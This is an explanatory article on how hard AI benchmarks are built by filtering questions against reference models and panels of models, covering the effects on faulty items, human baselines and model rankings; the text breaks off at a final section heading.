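# Keeping AI benchmarks hard: filtering questions against current models and having experts answer them with the option to decline

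## Why benchmark builders remove easy questions and ask experts to answer the rest

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers give to models to measure an ability. Each question forms an *item* together with its *answer key*, the answer that counts as correct. The usual score is accuracy, which *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, defines as the proportion of correct outputs across the items. An output counts as correct if it agrees with the key, even if the key is wrong. Builders finalize the keys at release, and *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) documents that later benchmarks copy them along with their errors.

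Readers of a benchmark score usually care about something broader than the questions. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a scoring rule that together represent some phenomenon. In GSM8K, for example, the task is to solve grade-school word problems, the rule is that answers must exactly match the key, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. How high a model scores doesn't show whether the task and rule are good evidence of that reasoning.

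### Saturation

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading models now score above 90% on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions from many academic subjects. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) reports that they also score above 90% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 reasoning tasks that were difficult for earlier models.

Very high scores carry little information. On a test of 1,000 items, a model that scores 94% gets only ten more items right than one that scores 93%, and luck can easily produce that gap. Suppose also that 30 answers in the key are wrong. A model that never makes a mistake would then score 97%, and up to half of the 60 answers marked wrong for the higher-scoring model may be right. Thirty errors is realistic, since Northcutt and colleagues (2021), cited in *MMGist* (2026), found that an average of 3.3%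 of labels were wrong across ten major benchmarks.

A benchmark is *saturated* when leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common this is. For each of 60 text benchmarks, they compared the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the statistical uncertainty of the scores. They rated 29 as highly or very highly saturated. That count is rough, because only about a fifth of the benchmarks stayed in the same category when they changed how uncertainty depends on the size of the test. The order of the benchmarks hardly changed, though. The index also depends only on how close the top models' scores are, so the 29 can include benchmarks on which the best models cluster at a low score. They call this clustering stagnation, and it may end when a better kind of model arrives.

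Saturation can be good news, because on a good test it means that models have learned the task. Reaching human scores doesn't necessarily saturate a test, since models can pass the human score and still differ from one another. But a developer who wants to compare two new models needs a test on which their scores differ, and developers do seem to drop tests that no longer show a difference. Their reports for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 give no MMLU score, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), though it cautions that a developer may also leave out a score because of cost or marketing.

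Akhtar and colleagues found no detectable benefit from keeping questions secret or asking for free-form answers as ways to slow saturation, though only four of their 60 benchmarks were private. Benchmarks curated by experts held up better than others of similar age. Larger benchmarks also held up better, but size helps only if the items still distinguish between models, and many items in old benchmarks do not. In *MMGist*, which covers 18 benchmarks that combine images and text, the models tested averaged above 90% accuracy on 49.7% of the items. An item that every model passes adds the same amount to every total, so removing such items lowers the scores and widens the gaps between models without requiring new questions.

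### The usual order of construction

Most builders of hard benchmarks follow roughly the same steps. Subject experts write questions, each with an answer key and often a worked solution. Models then attempt the questions, and the builders drop the ones the models solve or send them back to the writers for changes. Reviewers read the remaining questions. In the more careful projects, experts who didn't write the questions and can't see the key then answer a sample, but many benchmarks skip this last step.

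*Adversarial filtering* means keeping or rewriting items according to whether chosen models, called *reference models*, fail them. Kazemi and colleagues use the term "reference model" for two Gemini models. They tested each new version of their tasks against both and made the tasks harder until both failed often enough. Other builders use a *panel*, a group of reference models whose answers count as votes. In *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, Li (2026) gives a made-up example of a panel of four, where an item stays if fewer than half of the members, meaning at most one, pass it.

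Question writers are poor judges of which questions models will find hard. NIST analysed the answers of 22 language models to GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and found only a weak relationship between the difficulty the writers had assigned and the difficulty for the models. Either people and models struggle with different things, or the writers misjudged difficulty even for people, and the data are not enough to tell which. In both cases, a builder who wants questions that models fail has to try them on models.

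Multiple-choice questions complicate the filter because of the *guessing floor*, the score that random choice among the options would give. Eight of the 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard have only two options, so random guessing would score 50% on them. If four models know nothing about a five-option question and guess independently, the chance that at least one of them picks the correct answer is 59%. A builder who deleted every such question that any of the four got right would discard more than half of the questions that none of them could do. This is why panel filters use thresholds, which can keep a question that a model answered correctly by luck.

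Whichever filtering rule is used, the remaining questions are no longer a fair sample of the ones the experts wrote. Li defines a benchmark as the part of a population that is kept when the benchmark is built. A score of 20% on the filtered set is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would do on an ordinary question from the same field.

Expert review can miss errors, because a reviewer who sees the answer key beside a question can find the key plausible without working the problem. On Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions had stumped several frontier models, reviewers did not have to verify a solution in full if that would take over five minutes. Educational testing has a stricter standard procedure, which Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Position*. Specialists review the items, and then the test developers try them on a representative sample of people before any score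 counts. Using the results, they check each item's *discrimination*, the correlation between success on that item and success on the rest of the test. When strong candidates miss an item that weak ones get right, the item may be faulty. Jiang and colleagues found such items in MMLU, and they found some with poor discrimination in its successor, MMLU-Pro, even after expert review. Poor discrimination does not prove that an item is faulty, but it is a reason to recheck it.

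### Difficulty and validity

A low benchmark score can result from difficult questions or faulty ones, and the score alone does not show which. *Difficulty* means that a sound question is rarely answered correctly. *Validity*, for a single question, means that it has one correct answer, that the key gives that answer, and that finding it takes the ability the benchmark claims to measure. A *faulty item* is invalid because its key is wrong or its wording allows no single answer.

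To illustrate the effect of a filter, suppose that the reference models and five mathematicians answer four invented questions on geometric counting as follows.

| Question | Answer key | Reference models | Filter | Five mathematicians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How many edges does a cube have? | 12 | 12 | drops it | – |
| In how many ways can dominoes exactly cover a 6-by-6 board? | 6,728 | assorted wrong numbers | keeps it | four answer 6,728, one declines |
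| How many faces does an octahedron have? | 6 | 8 | keeps it | all answer 8 |
| How many squares are there on a chessboard? | 204 | 64 | keeps it | three answer 64, two answer 204 |

The cube question is sound but easy, so the filter rightly removes it. The domino question is sound and hard, which is what the builder wanted. The octahedron question has a wrong answer key because somebody entered the number of corners. The models answer it correctly but are marked wrong, so the filter keeps the question as if it were difficult. The chessboard question has two defensible answers, 204 if squares of every size count and 64 if only the small ones do.

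The filter has tested only whether the models disagree with the answer key, and it has raised the share of faulty questions from half to two thirds. This happens whenever models solve sound questions more often than they match a wrong or arbitrary key, and the effect grows as the models improve. If the reference models answered every sound question correctly, only faulty questions would remain.

Real benchmarks show the same mixture of hard and defective questions. In *MMGist*, 12 models attempted 23,250 items, and on 695 of them no model gave the answer listed as correct. Manual checking confirmed defects in 27.8% of the 695, or about 190 items. The other 72% may well have been difficult, so failure by every model is a useful but unreliable sign of difficulty. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a smaller check on statistics exams with 73 multiple-choice questions. The researchers checked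 the original exam papers for every question that at most one model had answered correctly. The listed answer was wrong for two questions, both from a high-school exam with 25 multiple-choice questions. Of the other questions they checked, some were hard, and others depended on an image or another question that the models had not been given.

The largest share of faults comes from coding. SWE-bench Verified asks models to repair real software and uses automated tests as the answer key. Human reviewers had already checked it to remove impossible tasks. When progress slowed near 80%, OpenAI's engineers audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks have tests that reject correct solutions, which amounts to at least 16% of the whole benchmark. The 59.4% applies only to tasks chosen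 because models failed them, but a filter would keep those same tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark, are also broken.

Grading can also mark a correct answer wrong even when the question is fine. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives the example of a grading program that accepts "4" and rejects "4.00".

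The remaining part of validity is that answering the question requires the ability it is meant to test. This is harder to judge from right and wrong answers. One BIG-Bench Hard task asked models to name a shape from a list of drawing commands, and Kazemi and colleagues point out that three line commands always meant a triangle. A model could therefore answer correctly by counting the commands, without understanding geometry. The domino question has a similar weakness, because someone may remember 6,728 from a table. A filter will not reveal these shortcuts, but an expert who has just answered the question can explain how they did it if asked.

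### What experts add, and under what conditions

An *expert baseline* is the measured accuracy of qualified people on a benchmark's items under stated conditions. It can test both difficulty and validity, but the average alone is a poor measure of either. In the example, five mathematicians have 15 chances to answer across the three remaining questions. Six of their answers match the key, so their accuracy is 40%. Anyone who saw only that figure would think the test was very hard.

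The questions differ in their individual answers. On the dominoes question, the people who answered agree with each other and with the key, which is good evidence that the question is sound. On the octahedron question they agree with each other but not with the key, and on the chessboard question they split. Either of these last two patterns could indicate a fault, but experts can also share a misconception or disagree on a sound but hard question, so someone still has to recheck the question. Strong models agreeing on an answer that contradicts the key can also indicate a fault, which is how the check in *Beyond Accuracy* found its two wrong keys. An ordinary filter misses this agreement because it records only whether each model passed.

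One mathematician declined the domino question. Declining to answer an item, whether by choosing an explicit option, skipping it or giving up, is called *abstention*. *Coverage* is the share of items attempted, here 14 of 15, or 93%. *Selective accuracy* is the share of attempted items answered correctly, here 6 of 14, or 43%, which is only slightly above the 40% for all 15. Allowing abstention also reduces guessing. When people must answer a multiple-choice question, some guesses match the answer key and make the question look easier than it was, while others look the same as considered disagreement with the key. If people can decline, an answer that contradicts the key deserves more attention because it is less likely to be a guess.

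The definition requires stated conditions, but builders often leave them out. Only 32.4% of the 445 benchmark articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed compared models with a human baseline at all. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 reports on benchmarks that ask questions about images and found no human baseline in 52 and a stated time limit in only one.

Kang and colleagues then measured how much testing conditions affect human accuracy, using ordinary volunteers and 960 questions from ten benchmarks. People who saw the image for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards answered 66.9% correctly. When they read the question first and had no time limit, accuracy on the same items rose to 81.0%. On one benchmark, accuracy differed by 24 points between conditions. Thirteen of 20 models beat people under the 80-millisecond limit, but only six beat people who had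 unlimited time. On V\*, a benchmark about small details in large images, the volunteers reached at most 60.6% even without a time limit, while the published human accuracy is 98.95%. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different samples and answer formats. Still, Kang and colleagues suspect that some of the details were too small to make out on a fixed-size screen. A builder who saw only the 60.6% could easily have concluded that the questions were hard.

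## Filtering against a single model: SWAG, HellaSwag, AFLite and Adversarial NLI

Adversarial filtering began as a way to remove shortcuts. By 2018 researchers had found that people who write test material leave stylistic patterns in it, called *annotation artifacts*, and that a model can often find the right answer from these patterns alone. One example is SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) notes that a program that only checks which short word sequences occur scored 67.0% on SNLI, against a baseline of 34.3%.

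### Replacing the wrong answers a classifier can spot

SWAG was their attempt to build a test without such patterns. Each of its 113,000 questions gives the beginning of a video caption and four ways it might continue. In one, a woman on a stage takes a seat at the piano, and the right ending has her putting her fingers on the keys. Most of the right endings come from real captions, while the wrong ones come from 1,023 candidates that a language model wrote for each caption.

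The filter starts with nine of these candidates per caption. In each round it splits the questions at random, trains a classifier on 80% of them to tell real endings from generated ones, and applies it to the other 20%. Where the classifier easily identifies a generated ending as fake, the filter replaces it with an unused candidate that the classifier rates as more likely to be real. The filter replaces two endings per question, then repeats with a new split.

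Zellers and colleagues deliberately used a shallow classifier, combining four small models based on features such as sentence length and common words, because style should not predict what happens next in a video. The classifier's accuracy fell from about 60% to nearly chance during filtering. Crowd workers then ranked the real ending against five generated ones, and the real ending was used as the correct answer only if a worker ranked it first or second, which happened 73.7% of the time. On a sample of 100 questions, the majority vote of five workers was right 88% of the time. The best model scored 59.2%, while random guessing would score 25%.

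BERT, a language model from Google, soon closed the gap, scoring 86.7%. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, investigated how. When they hid the beginning of the caption and showed BERT only the four endings, it still scored 74.8%. When they also shuffled the words within each ending, it scored 60.4%, more than the best earlier model had scored with the full question. Nobody can work out what happens next without knowing what came before, so BERT must mostly have been recognising machine-written text.

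A better classifier alone would not have fixed this. When Zellers and colleagues reran the filter with BERT as the classifier, BERT's accuracy on endings from SWAG's old language model never dropped below about 75%, because there were too few convincing candidates to swap in. With endings from GPT, an early OpenAI model, accuracy fell below 30%.

HellaSwag therefore used GPT to write the endings and BERT-Large, the bigger version of BERT, as the reference model. It has 70,000 questions, drawn from video captions and from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles. People scored 95.6%, again by majority vote of five, and BERT-Large scored 47.3%. That was still the highest score of any model tested, so a reference model can outscore other models on the questions it was used to filter.

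The 95.6% human score describes questions that the builders selected partly because people could answer them. Straight after filtering, people got only 60% of the caption questions right. Many of the supposedly wrong endings were realistic, which made the questions faulty. Workers then rated the endings over several rounds, and the builders replaced the realistic ones and kept only the questions on which workers agreed most. This removed many of the faulty questions. Human accuracy on the captions rose to 94%, and BERT's accuracy rose too.

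### AFLite: deleting predictable items

SWAG's method needs replacement answers and a newly trained model in every round. AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, only deletes items, so it works on any large set of questions that already has answer keys. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to build a larger version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense. The challenge's questions come in pairs that differ by a word or so. If a trophy does not fit into a suitcase because "it" is too large, "it" is the trophy. If "it" is too small, "it" is the suitcase. A model that always associates the same word with the same answer will get one question of the pair wrong.

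Crowd workers wrote 77,000 questions, and other workers judged 53,000 of them valid. AFLite then ran as follows.

1. Train RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT, on 6,000 of the questions and set these aside for good. Use the trained model to turn every other question into a list of numbers. These representations stay fixed from here on.
2. Pick 10,000 questions at random and train a simple linear classifier to predict the answer from the numbers. Let it predict the answers to all the questions it was not trained on. Do this 64 times with different random splits.
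3. Give each question a *predictability score*, the share of these predictions that were correct.
4. Delete the 500 questions with the highest scores, but only those that score at least 0.75.
5. Return to step 2 with the remaining questions. Stop once a round finds fewer than 500 questions to delete, or when fewer than 10,000 are left.

In the first round, about 50 of the 64 classifiers will not have trained on a given question. If 40 of those 50 answer it correctly, the question's score is 0.80 and the filter may delete it.

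Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, give the reasoning behind the loop. They want the subset of items on which such a classifier does worst when it has to predict items it has not seen. For a set S of items with predictability scores s(i), the classifier's expected accuracy is just the average score:

R(S) = (1/|S|) × Σ s(i)

Deleting the highest-scoring examples lowers this average. It also changes what the next classifiers can learn from, so the old scores no longer hold and step 2 has to run again. Finding the best subset would mean searching an astronomical number of them, so AFLite approximates it, which takes far less computation. The repetition matters in practice, since RoBERTa scored 72.1% on what was left of SNLI when Le Bras and colleagues filtered it in a single pass with one model, and 62.6% when they used the full loop.

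WinoGrande ended up with 12,282 questions. People scored 94.0%, and the best models scored between 59.4% and 79.1%, depending on how much training data they had. Models had already reached around 90% on a variant of the original Winograd Schema Challenge. In one deleted pair of questions, a monkey loved playing with balls but ignored blocks because he found "them" exciting in one version and dull in the other. A model can solve both versions by matching the positive word to the thing the monkey loved. The pair was a problem because many writers had used the same pattern, though neither question looks defective on its own.

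The filter also damaged the paired design it was meant to protect, because it often deleted one question of a pair and kept the other. Sakaguchi and colleagues say about a third of the remaining questions have lost their partner, while *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) puts it at slightly more than half. That paper also argues that many of the filtered sentences do not meet the criteria for a Winograd schema. By then a system called UNICORN had reached 91.2% on WinoGrande, "despite little progress in commonsense reasoning". Filtering against RoBERTa had kept the benchmark hard for perhaps two years. GPT-4 later scored 87.5% after seeing only a few examples, according to *WinoWhat* (2025).

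Le Bras and colleagues tested AFLite more thoroughly on SNLI. Filtering cut the training data from 550,000 examples to 92,000, so they also trained models on a random subset of that size to see whether having less data explained the drop in accuracy.

| Accuracy on SNLI | All data | Random subset | Filtered data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 88.3% | 62.6% |
| RoBERTa, shown only the second sentence | 72.0% | 70.4% | 48.5% |
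| People | 88.1% | 88.1% | 77.8% |

The middle row is the best evidence that the filter removes artifacts, because the second sentence alone should not reveal the answer, and after filtering it reveals much less. Models trained on a filtered version of SNLI also did better on HANS, a separate test of whether models rely on superficial overlap between sentences. On one of its three parts, accuracy rose from 28.2% to 46.3%.

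In the bottom row, human accuracy fell by ten points. It should have stayed about the same if the filter removed only shortcuts. Le Bras and colleagues accept that AFLite may remove genuinely easy items as well as biased ones. A larger share of ambiguous or wrongly labelled items would also lower human accuracy.

### Adversarial NLI: people write until the model fails

AFLite can only select from existing questions. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) had people write new ones and test them against a model as they wrote. The task is the same as in SNLI. A crowd worker received a short passage and a target label, such as "contradiction", and wrote a sentence that had that relation to the passage. The worker immediately saw the model's answer and its confidence in each label. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in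 later ones.

A sentence that fooled the model went to two other people, who each labelled it themselves. If both agreed with the writer, it counted as a good example. If they disagreed with each other, a third person broke the tie. The development and test sets contain only examples that the model got wrong and people confirmed. After each round, Nie and colleagues trained a stronger model, partly on the new examples, and workers wrote new sentences to fool it.

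The confirmation rates help show how many faulty items a filter lets in. The last column is the third divided by the second. For round 3, the table includes only Wikipedia passages because the other rounds used no other source.

| Round and reference model | Examples the model got wrong | Wrong and confirmed by people | Share of errors confirmed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, BERT-Large | 29.7% | 18.3% | 62% |
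| 2, several RoBERTa models | 16.6% | 8.1% | 49% |
| 3, RoBERTa models with more training | 14.8% | 6.9% | 47% |

By the second round, people confirmed only about half of the model's apparent errors. Without this check, much of the test would have consisted of examples where the writer was wrong or the answer was debatable. The share of real errors fell as the models got better, as expected. The check seems to have worked well, since a linguist who later reviewed 500 development examples from each round flagged only 3–4% as ambiguous or debatable.

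The scores already suggested another problem, that the models' ranking depended partly on which model the workers had been trying to fool. Nie and colleagues trained BERT, RoBERTa and a third model, XLNet, on the same data. On an ordinary test of the same task, RoBERTa led BERT by 91.0% to 86.0%. Its lead grew to 16 points on the round 1 examples, which workers wrote to fool BERT. On round 3, which they wrote to fool RoBERTa, the lead shrank to less than one point, and XLNet scored higher than both models.

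### Eighteen reference models on the same data

Phang, Chen and colleagues measured this dependence systematically in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021). They ran AFLite with each of 18 language models as the reference model, from very small ones to the strongest DeBERTa models of the time, and tested all 18 on every filtered set. The data came from SNLI, its more varied successor MNLI, and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA.

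Phang and colleagues first had to change the algorithm, since the original filters training and test items together. In their version, the simple classifiers learn only from training items. In each round the classifiers also make predictions on the test items, and the filter deletes every test item that scores 0.75 or more, with no limit on the number. The first round usually removed more than half of the test items. They trained the models they evaluated separately from the ones that supplied the representations, and averaged the results over three runs of each.

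Filtering with a stronger reference model made the tests harder for nearly every model. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest DeBERTa model, where guessing gives about 33%. Scores on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA fell less and mostly stayed well above chance. A few of the weakest models did slightly better as the reference model got stronger, possibly because weak models rely on crude rules of thumb. Filtering with a weak reference model would then leave the items that break those rules, while a strong one can solve those items, so filtering removes them.

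The models' ranking changed with the reference model used for filtering, most of all on SNLI and MNLI. Phang and colleagues suggest that the filtered sets may be unreliable for comparing models, or that the changes may just be noise among scores close to chance. The second explanation has some support. If 18 models are spread between 35% and 45%, neighbours are only about 0.6 points apart on average. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, where scores stayed further above chance, the stronger models still tended to score higher, though their exact order varied.

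However, noise can't explain how the reference models' own rankings changed. When a model was tested on questions filtered with its own pretrained base, it usually dropped several places and never rose. The only models that didn't drop were the weakest, which were already at the bottom. Random shuffling would have moved some mid-ranked models up.

Phang and colleagues also examined how often human annotators agreed on the labels. Five annotators had labelled each test item in SNLI and MNLI, and an item was included only if at least three labels matched. Average agreement was 88.5% on the full MNLI set, 73.2% on the items that survived the strongest filter, and 90.6% on those deleted in the first round. The SNLI figures were almost the same. The stronger the reference model, the more the test consisted of items that people disagreed about. Some of these items may simply be hard, but scoring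 against a single key accepts only one label even when people disagree. Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more labels for such items and asking models to predict how people's answers divide.

They found similar signs in Adversarial NLI. On rounds 2 and 3, most models scored at chance and only the largest DeBERTa models did better, while RoBERTa-Large, the model its writers had targeted, scored clearly below chance. This evidence is more limited because few such collections exist. They advise testing a wide range of models and never judging a filtered benchmark's difficulty by its own reference model's score.

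### Is a model's failure the right thing to select for?

Earlier in 2021, Samuel Bowman (also a co-author of the study with 18 models) and Dahl had made a more basic objection in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* They argue that collecting examples on which current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. A test of reading should cover all the skills that reading takes, but a filter removes whatever the reference model can already do, even if it is essential to the task. If the reference model handles negation well, the filter removes questions about negation, and a later model that handles negation badly won't lose points for it.

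This also rewards models for being different from the reference model instead of better. Suppose the reference model fails 20 of 100 sound items and the builder keeps only those 20. Model B also fails 20 of the original 100, but a different 20. Model C fails only 10, all of them among the 20 the builder kept. C scores 90% on the full test, where the other two score 80%, but on the filtered test C scores 50% and B scores 100%. Bowman and Dahl worry that a developer could exploit this, for example by avoiding the data on which the reference model was trained.

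Bowman and Dahl would rather keep ordinary test sets and make them broader, more carefully labelled and much larger. Making them larger is the expensive part. A few thousand items are enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%, but detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. By their optimistic estimate, 500,000 examples with ten labels each would cost over a million dollars. A filter avoids this cost because a test made of hard items can separate models with far fewer of them. They do see a place for adversarial competitions that would compare how difficult it is to find valid examples that defeat each of several systems. Every system would face its own attack, so none would benefit from not having been the target.

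The main defences of adversarial collection are older than this objection, so they answer only part of it. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers and colleagues argued that benchmarks should evolve along with models. When models solve one benchmark, researchers should build another in the same format against the new best model, and the task itself is solved only when they can no longer build one. On this view, researchers remove easy material on purpose, because they want to find what models still cannot do. This is a fair answer for readers who use the score as a list of remaining weaknesses, but it doesn't help those who use it to measure the whole ability or to rank two models that fail in different places.

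Nie and colleagues made a similar case for new rounds, and they had evidence that their examples captured more than the quirks of a single model. Adding the examples to RoBERTa's training data raised its score on a separate test of numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6%. They also sorted their development examples into six types of inference and found all six in every round. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020) later extended this labelling to the complete development sets. The mix of types changed between rounds, however, with numerical reasoning appearing in 38% of first-round examples and at most 17% of third-round examples. Some of that shift may come from the new kinds of text in round 3, but Bowman and Dahl would also predict it if the later models had learned to handle numbers.

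Nie and colleagues and Phang and colleagues both suggested using a more varied group of reference models, so that no single model's weaknesses determine which items are kept. Phang and colleagues expected this to reduce the penalty for the reference model but not to fix the tendency to keep items that annotators disagree about. Later benchmarks did use panels of models, but Li has since measured that including a model's vote can still lower that model's score.

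## Voting by a panel of models: MMLU-Pro and BigCodeBench-Hard

MMLU-Pro and BigCodeBench-Hard, both released in 2024, exclude questions that too many models on a panel answer correctly. Voting should weaken the dependence on a single reference model, a problem that Phang and colleagues had found.

### The two voting rules

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) built *MMLU-Pro* as a harder successor to MMLU. They started with 13,937 four-option MMLU questions, had eight small models answer them, and dropped every question that more than four of the models got right. This removed 5,886 questions, or 42%.

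Lucky guesses alone would rarely meet the threshold. If all eight models guessed independently, the chance that five or more would be right is below 3%.

Several of the eight models were closely related. Four were Llama-2 models from Meta, in two sizes, each with a base and a chat version. Two were versions of Yi-6B, and the others were Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. If all four Llama-2 models failed a question, it stayed in the test even when the other four got it right. The same was true for any four models, but related models are more likely to fail the same questions.

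The panel's abilities also changed the mix of subjects. The vote removed 60% of the business questions and 57% of the history questions, but only 16% of the mathematics questions. Wang and colleagues take a high removal rate to mean a subject's questions are fairly simple. But it may just reflect what small models of that time were good at, the kind of selection Bowman and Dahl objected to.

After the vote, Wang and colleagues added about 5,200 questions from other sources, used GPT-4-Turbo to expand most questions to ten options, and had experts review the result. Among the MMLU questions, the reviewers found 350 wrong answer keys and 385 unusable questions, such as those that needed a missing image. If these don't overlap, they make up about 9% of the 8,051 questions kept after the vote. The reviewers also found 1,953 cases in which an option listed as wrong was right, mostly among the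 newly generated options. Wang and colleagues don't report a fault rate for the questions they had already discarded, so we can't tell from these counts whether the vote raised the share of faulty questions. The review missed some errors, since some of the faulty answer keys that *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* traces into later benchmarks come from MMLU-Pro.

MMLU-Pro separated models better than MMLU. GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU and 72.6% on MMLU-Pro, and its lead over GPT-4-Turbo grew from about two points to nine. The vote explains only part of the improvement, because the extra options lowered the expected score from random guessing from 25% to about 10%, and many of the added questions were hard calculations.

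BigCodeBench-Hard is a selection of 148 tasks from BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks that each require several software libraries. Hugging Face's *Announcing BigCodeBench-Hard, and More* (2024) gives four conditions for a task:

- It resembles a real question from the programming forum Stack Overflow.
- It needs more than two libraries.
- Its reference solution is longer than the average for BigCodeBench.
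- Fewer than half of the models on the leaderboard solve it.

The panel therefore consisted of the models on the ranking, which numbered 96 after an update in the same announcement. BigCodeBench-Hard removes a task that exactly half of the models solve, whereas MMLU-Pro keeps a question that exactly four of its eight models answer correctly.

The builders found that models performed quite differently on the hard tasks than on the full set, and suggested that some, such as GPT-4o, had over-fitted to easy tasks. Li later compared how every pair of models ranked on the two sets. Of 11,628 pairs, 935 changed places, but random selections of 148 tasks produce between 615 and 975 such changes. A test this small will reorder models with similar scores whichever tasks it contains, so over-fitting is not needed to explain the overall reordering. The builders also reported that their order for four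 leading models matched a private leaderboard. Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, so the match is some evidence in favour of the chosen tasks, though it covers very few models.

### Why a member's own vote can't raise its score

Suppose four models vote on four questions, and a question stays if fewer than half of the models (at most one) answer it correctly. The last column shows the result if model A's answer had changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

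| Question | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Result | If A's answer had gone the other way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | right | right | right | wrong | dropped | dropped |
| 2 | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | stays | stays |
| 3 | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | stays | dropped |
| 4 | right | wrong | right | wrong | dropped | stays |

Model A answers three of the four questions correctly, but only one of the two that stay, questions 2 and 3. Its vote matters only when exactly one of the other models is right, as on questions 3 and 4. Such a question stays if A gets it wrong and is removed if A gets it right.

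Suppose an outside model that gets question 3 right and question 4 wrong replaces A on the panel. Question 3 drops out, question 4 stays, and A scores 100% on the two remaining questions, though its answers haven't changed. If the outside model had agreed with A on questions 3 and 4, the same questions would have stayed as with A on the panel, and A would still have scored 50%.

Li proves that this holds for every panel, threshold and pool of questions. Let

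- n be the number of questions that stay when the member votes,
- x be the number of these that would drop out if an outside model had its seat,
- y be the number that stay only if the outside model has the seat,
- a be the member's accuracy on the questions that stay when it votes, and
- a′ be its accuracy on the questions that stay when the outside model votes.

The member gets all x questions wrong and all y questions right. Replacing the outside model with the member therefore takes away y correct answers and adds x wrong ones. Counting the correct answers and the questions before and after gives

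a′ − a = (x·a′ + y·(1 − a′)) / n

Nothing on the right-hand side can be negative, so the member never scores higher when it votes than when the outside model votes in its place. In the example, n = 2, x = 1, y = 1 and a′ = 100%, which gives the drop of 50 points.

The proof requires the answers that voted to be the same answers that count towards the score. Suppose instead that the score comes from other answers, such as the member's answers to a reworded prompt or the answers of a related model. If these are right on a share p of the x questions and a share q of the y questions, the formula becomes

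a′ − a = (x·(a′ − p) + y·(q − a′)) / n

where a and a′ are now the accuracies of those other answers. With p = 0 and q = 1 this is the first formula. Otherwise the result can be positive or negative, and someone has to measure it. It will be positive if the other answers tend to fail where the member failed and succeed where it succeeded.

### How many points a vote costs

To measure the penalty, Li drew 100 random panels of each size from models whose answers to BigCodeBench and MMLU were already public, and applied the published voting rules. Li then replaced one member with an outside model and scored the removed member on the resulting questions. As a control, Li replaced a different member with the same outside model and scored the first member again. The penalty is the difference between the first member's two scores.

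On BigCodeBench, a member lost 4.07 points with eight models on the panel and 0.39 with 96, and doubling the panel roughly halved this penalty. On MMLU, a member lost 6.48 points with eight models and 1.03 with 64. Enlarging the panel helped less on MMLU. The penalty multiplied by the number of members rose from 39 for a panel of four to 66 for a panel of 64, whereas it would have stayed constant if each doubling had halved the penalty.

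For the real BigCodeBench-Hard, a penalty of about 0.4 points would hardly matter, because one of its 148 tasks is worth 0.7 points. MMLU-Pro had only eight voters, so each model on its panel could lose more points.

A large random panel also contains more models related to each member. Li groups related models into *lines*, such as all the Qwen models. On MMLU with 64 voters, the penalty was about 1.7 points when a member's whole line was removed from the panel, compared with 1.03 when only the member was removed. Adding more models did not steadily reduce this extra penalty, which varied between 0.25 and 1.26 points across panel sizes on MMLU and between 0.09 and 0.25 on BigCodeBench.

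Li next tested whether the penalty extends to answers that weren't used in the vote. BigCodeBench poses each task in two formats, one with a detailed description inside the code and one with a shorter request in ordinary language. When the vote used answers to the detailed version and models were scored on their answers to the short version, members of an eight-model panel lost 1.24 points, compared with 4.05 on the answers used in the vote. Between 31% and 34% of the penalty remained across panel sizes from four to 64 and with the formats swapped. About a third of the penalty therefore seems to come from weaknesses that a model keeps when the wording changes. Both formats use the same tasks, so the result doesn't show what would happen on new ones.

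Models related to panel members can lose points even if they have no vote. For each of seven model lines, Li compared two kinds of eight-model panel. The concentrated panel had four models from the line. The spread panel kept one of those four and replaced the other three with models of similar ability from lines not yet on the panel. Li then scored non-voting models from the line and compared them with similar models from lines that had the same seats on both panels.

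The non-voting relatives scored 0.66 points lower on the questions that the concentrated panel kept (95% interval 0.51 to 0.80). This is a small effect, since Li had decided beforehand to call an effect material only if it reached one point. It was detectable for six of the seven lines, all except Mistral. These scores came from the short prompts while the votes came from the detailed ones, so the fair comparison is with the 1.24 points that a voting member lost under the same conditions. Sharing a line with half of the panel therefore lowered a model's score about half as much as having a vote did.

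### What happened to MMLU-Pro's panel

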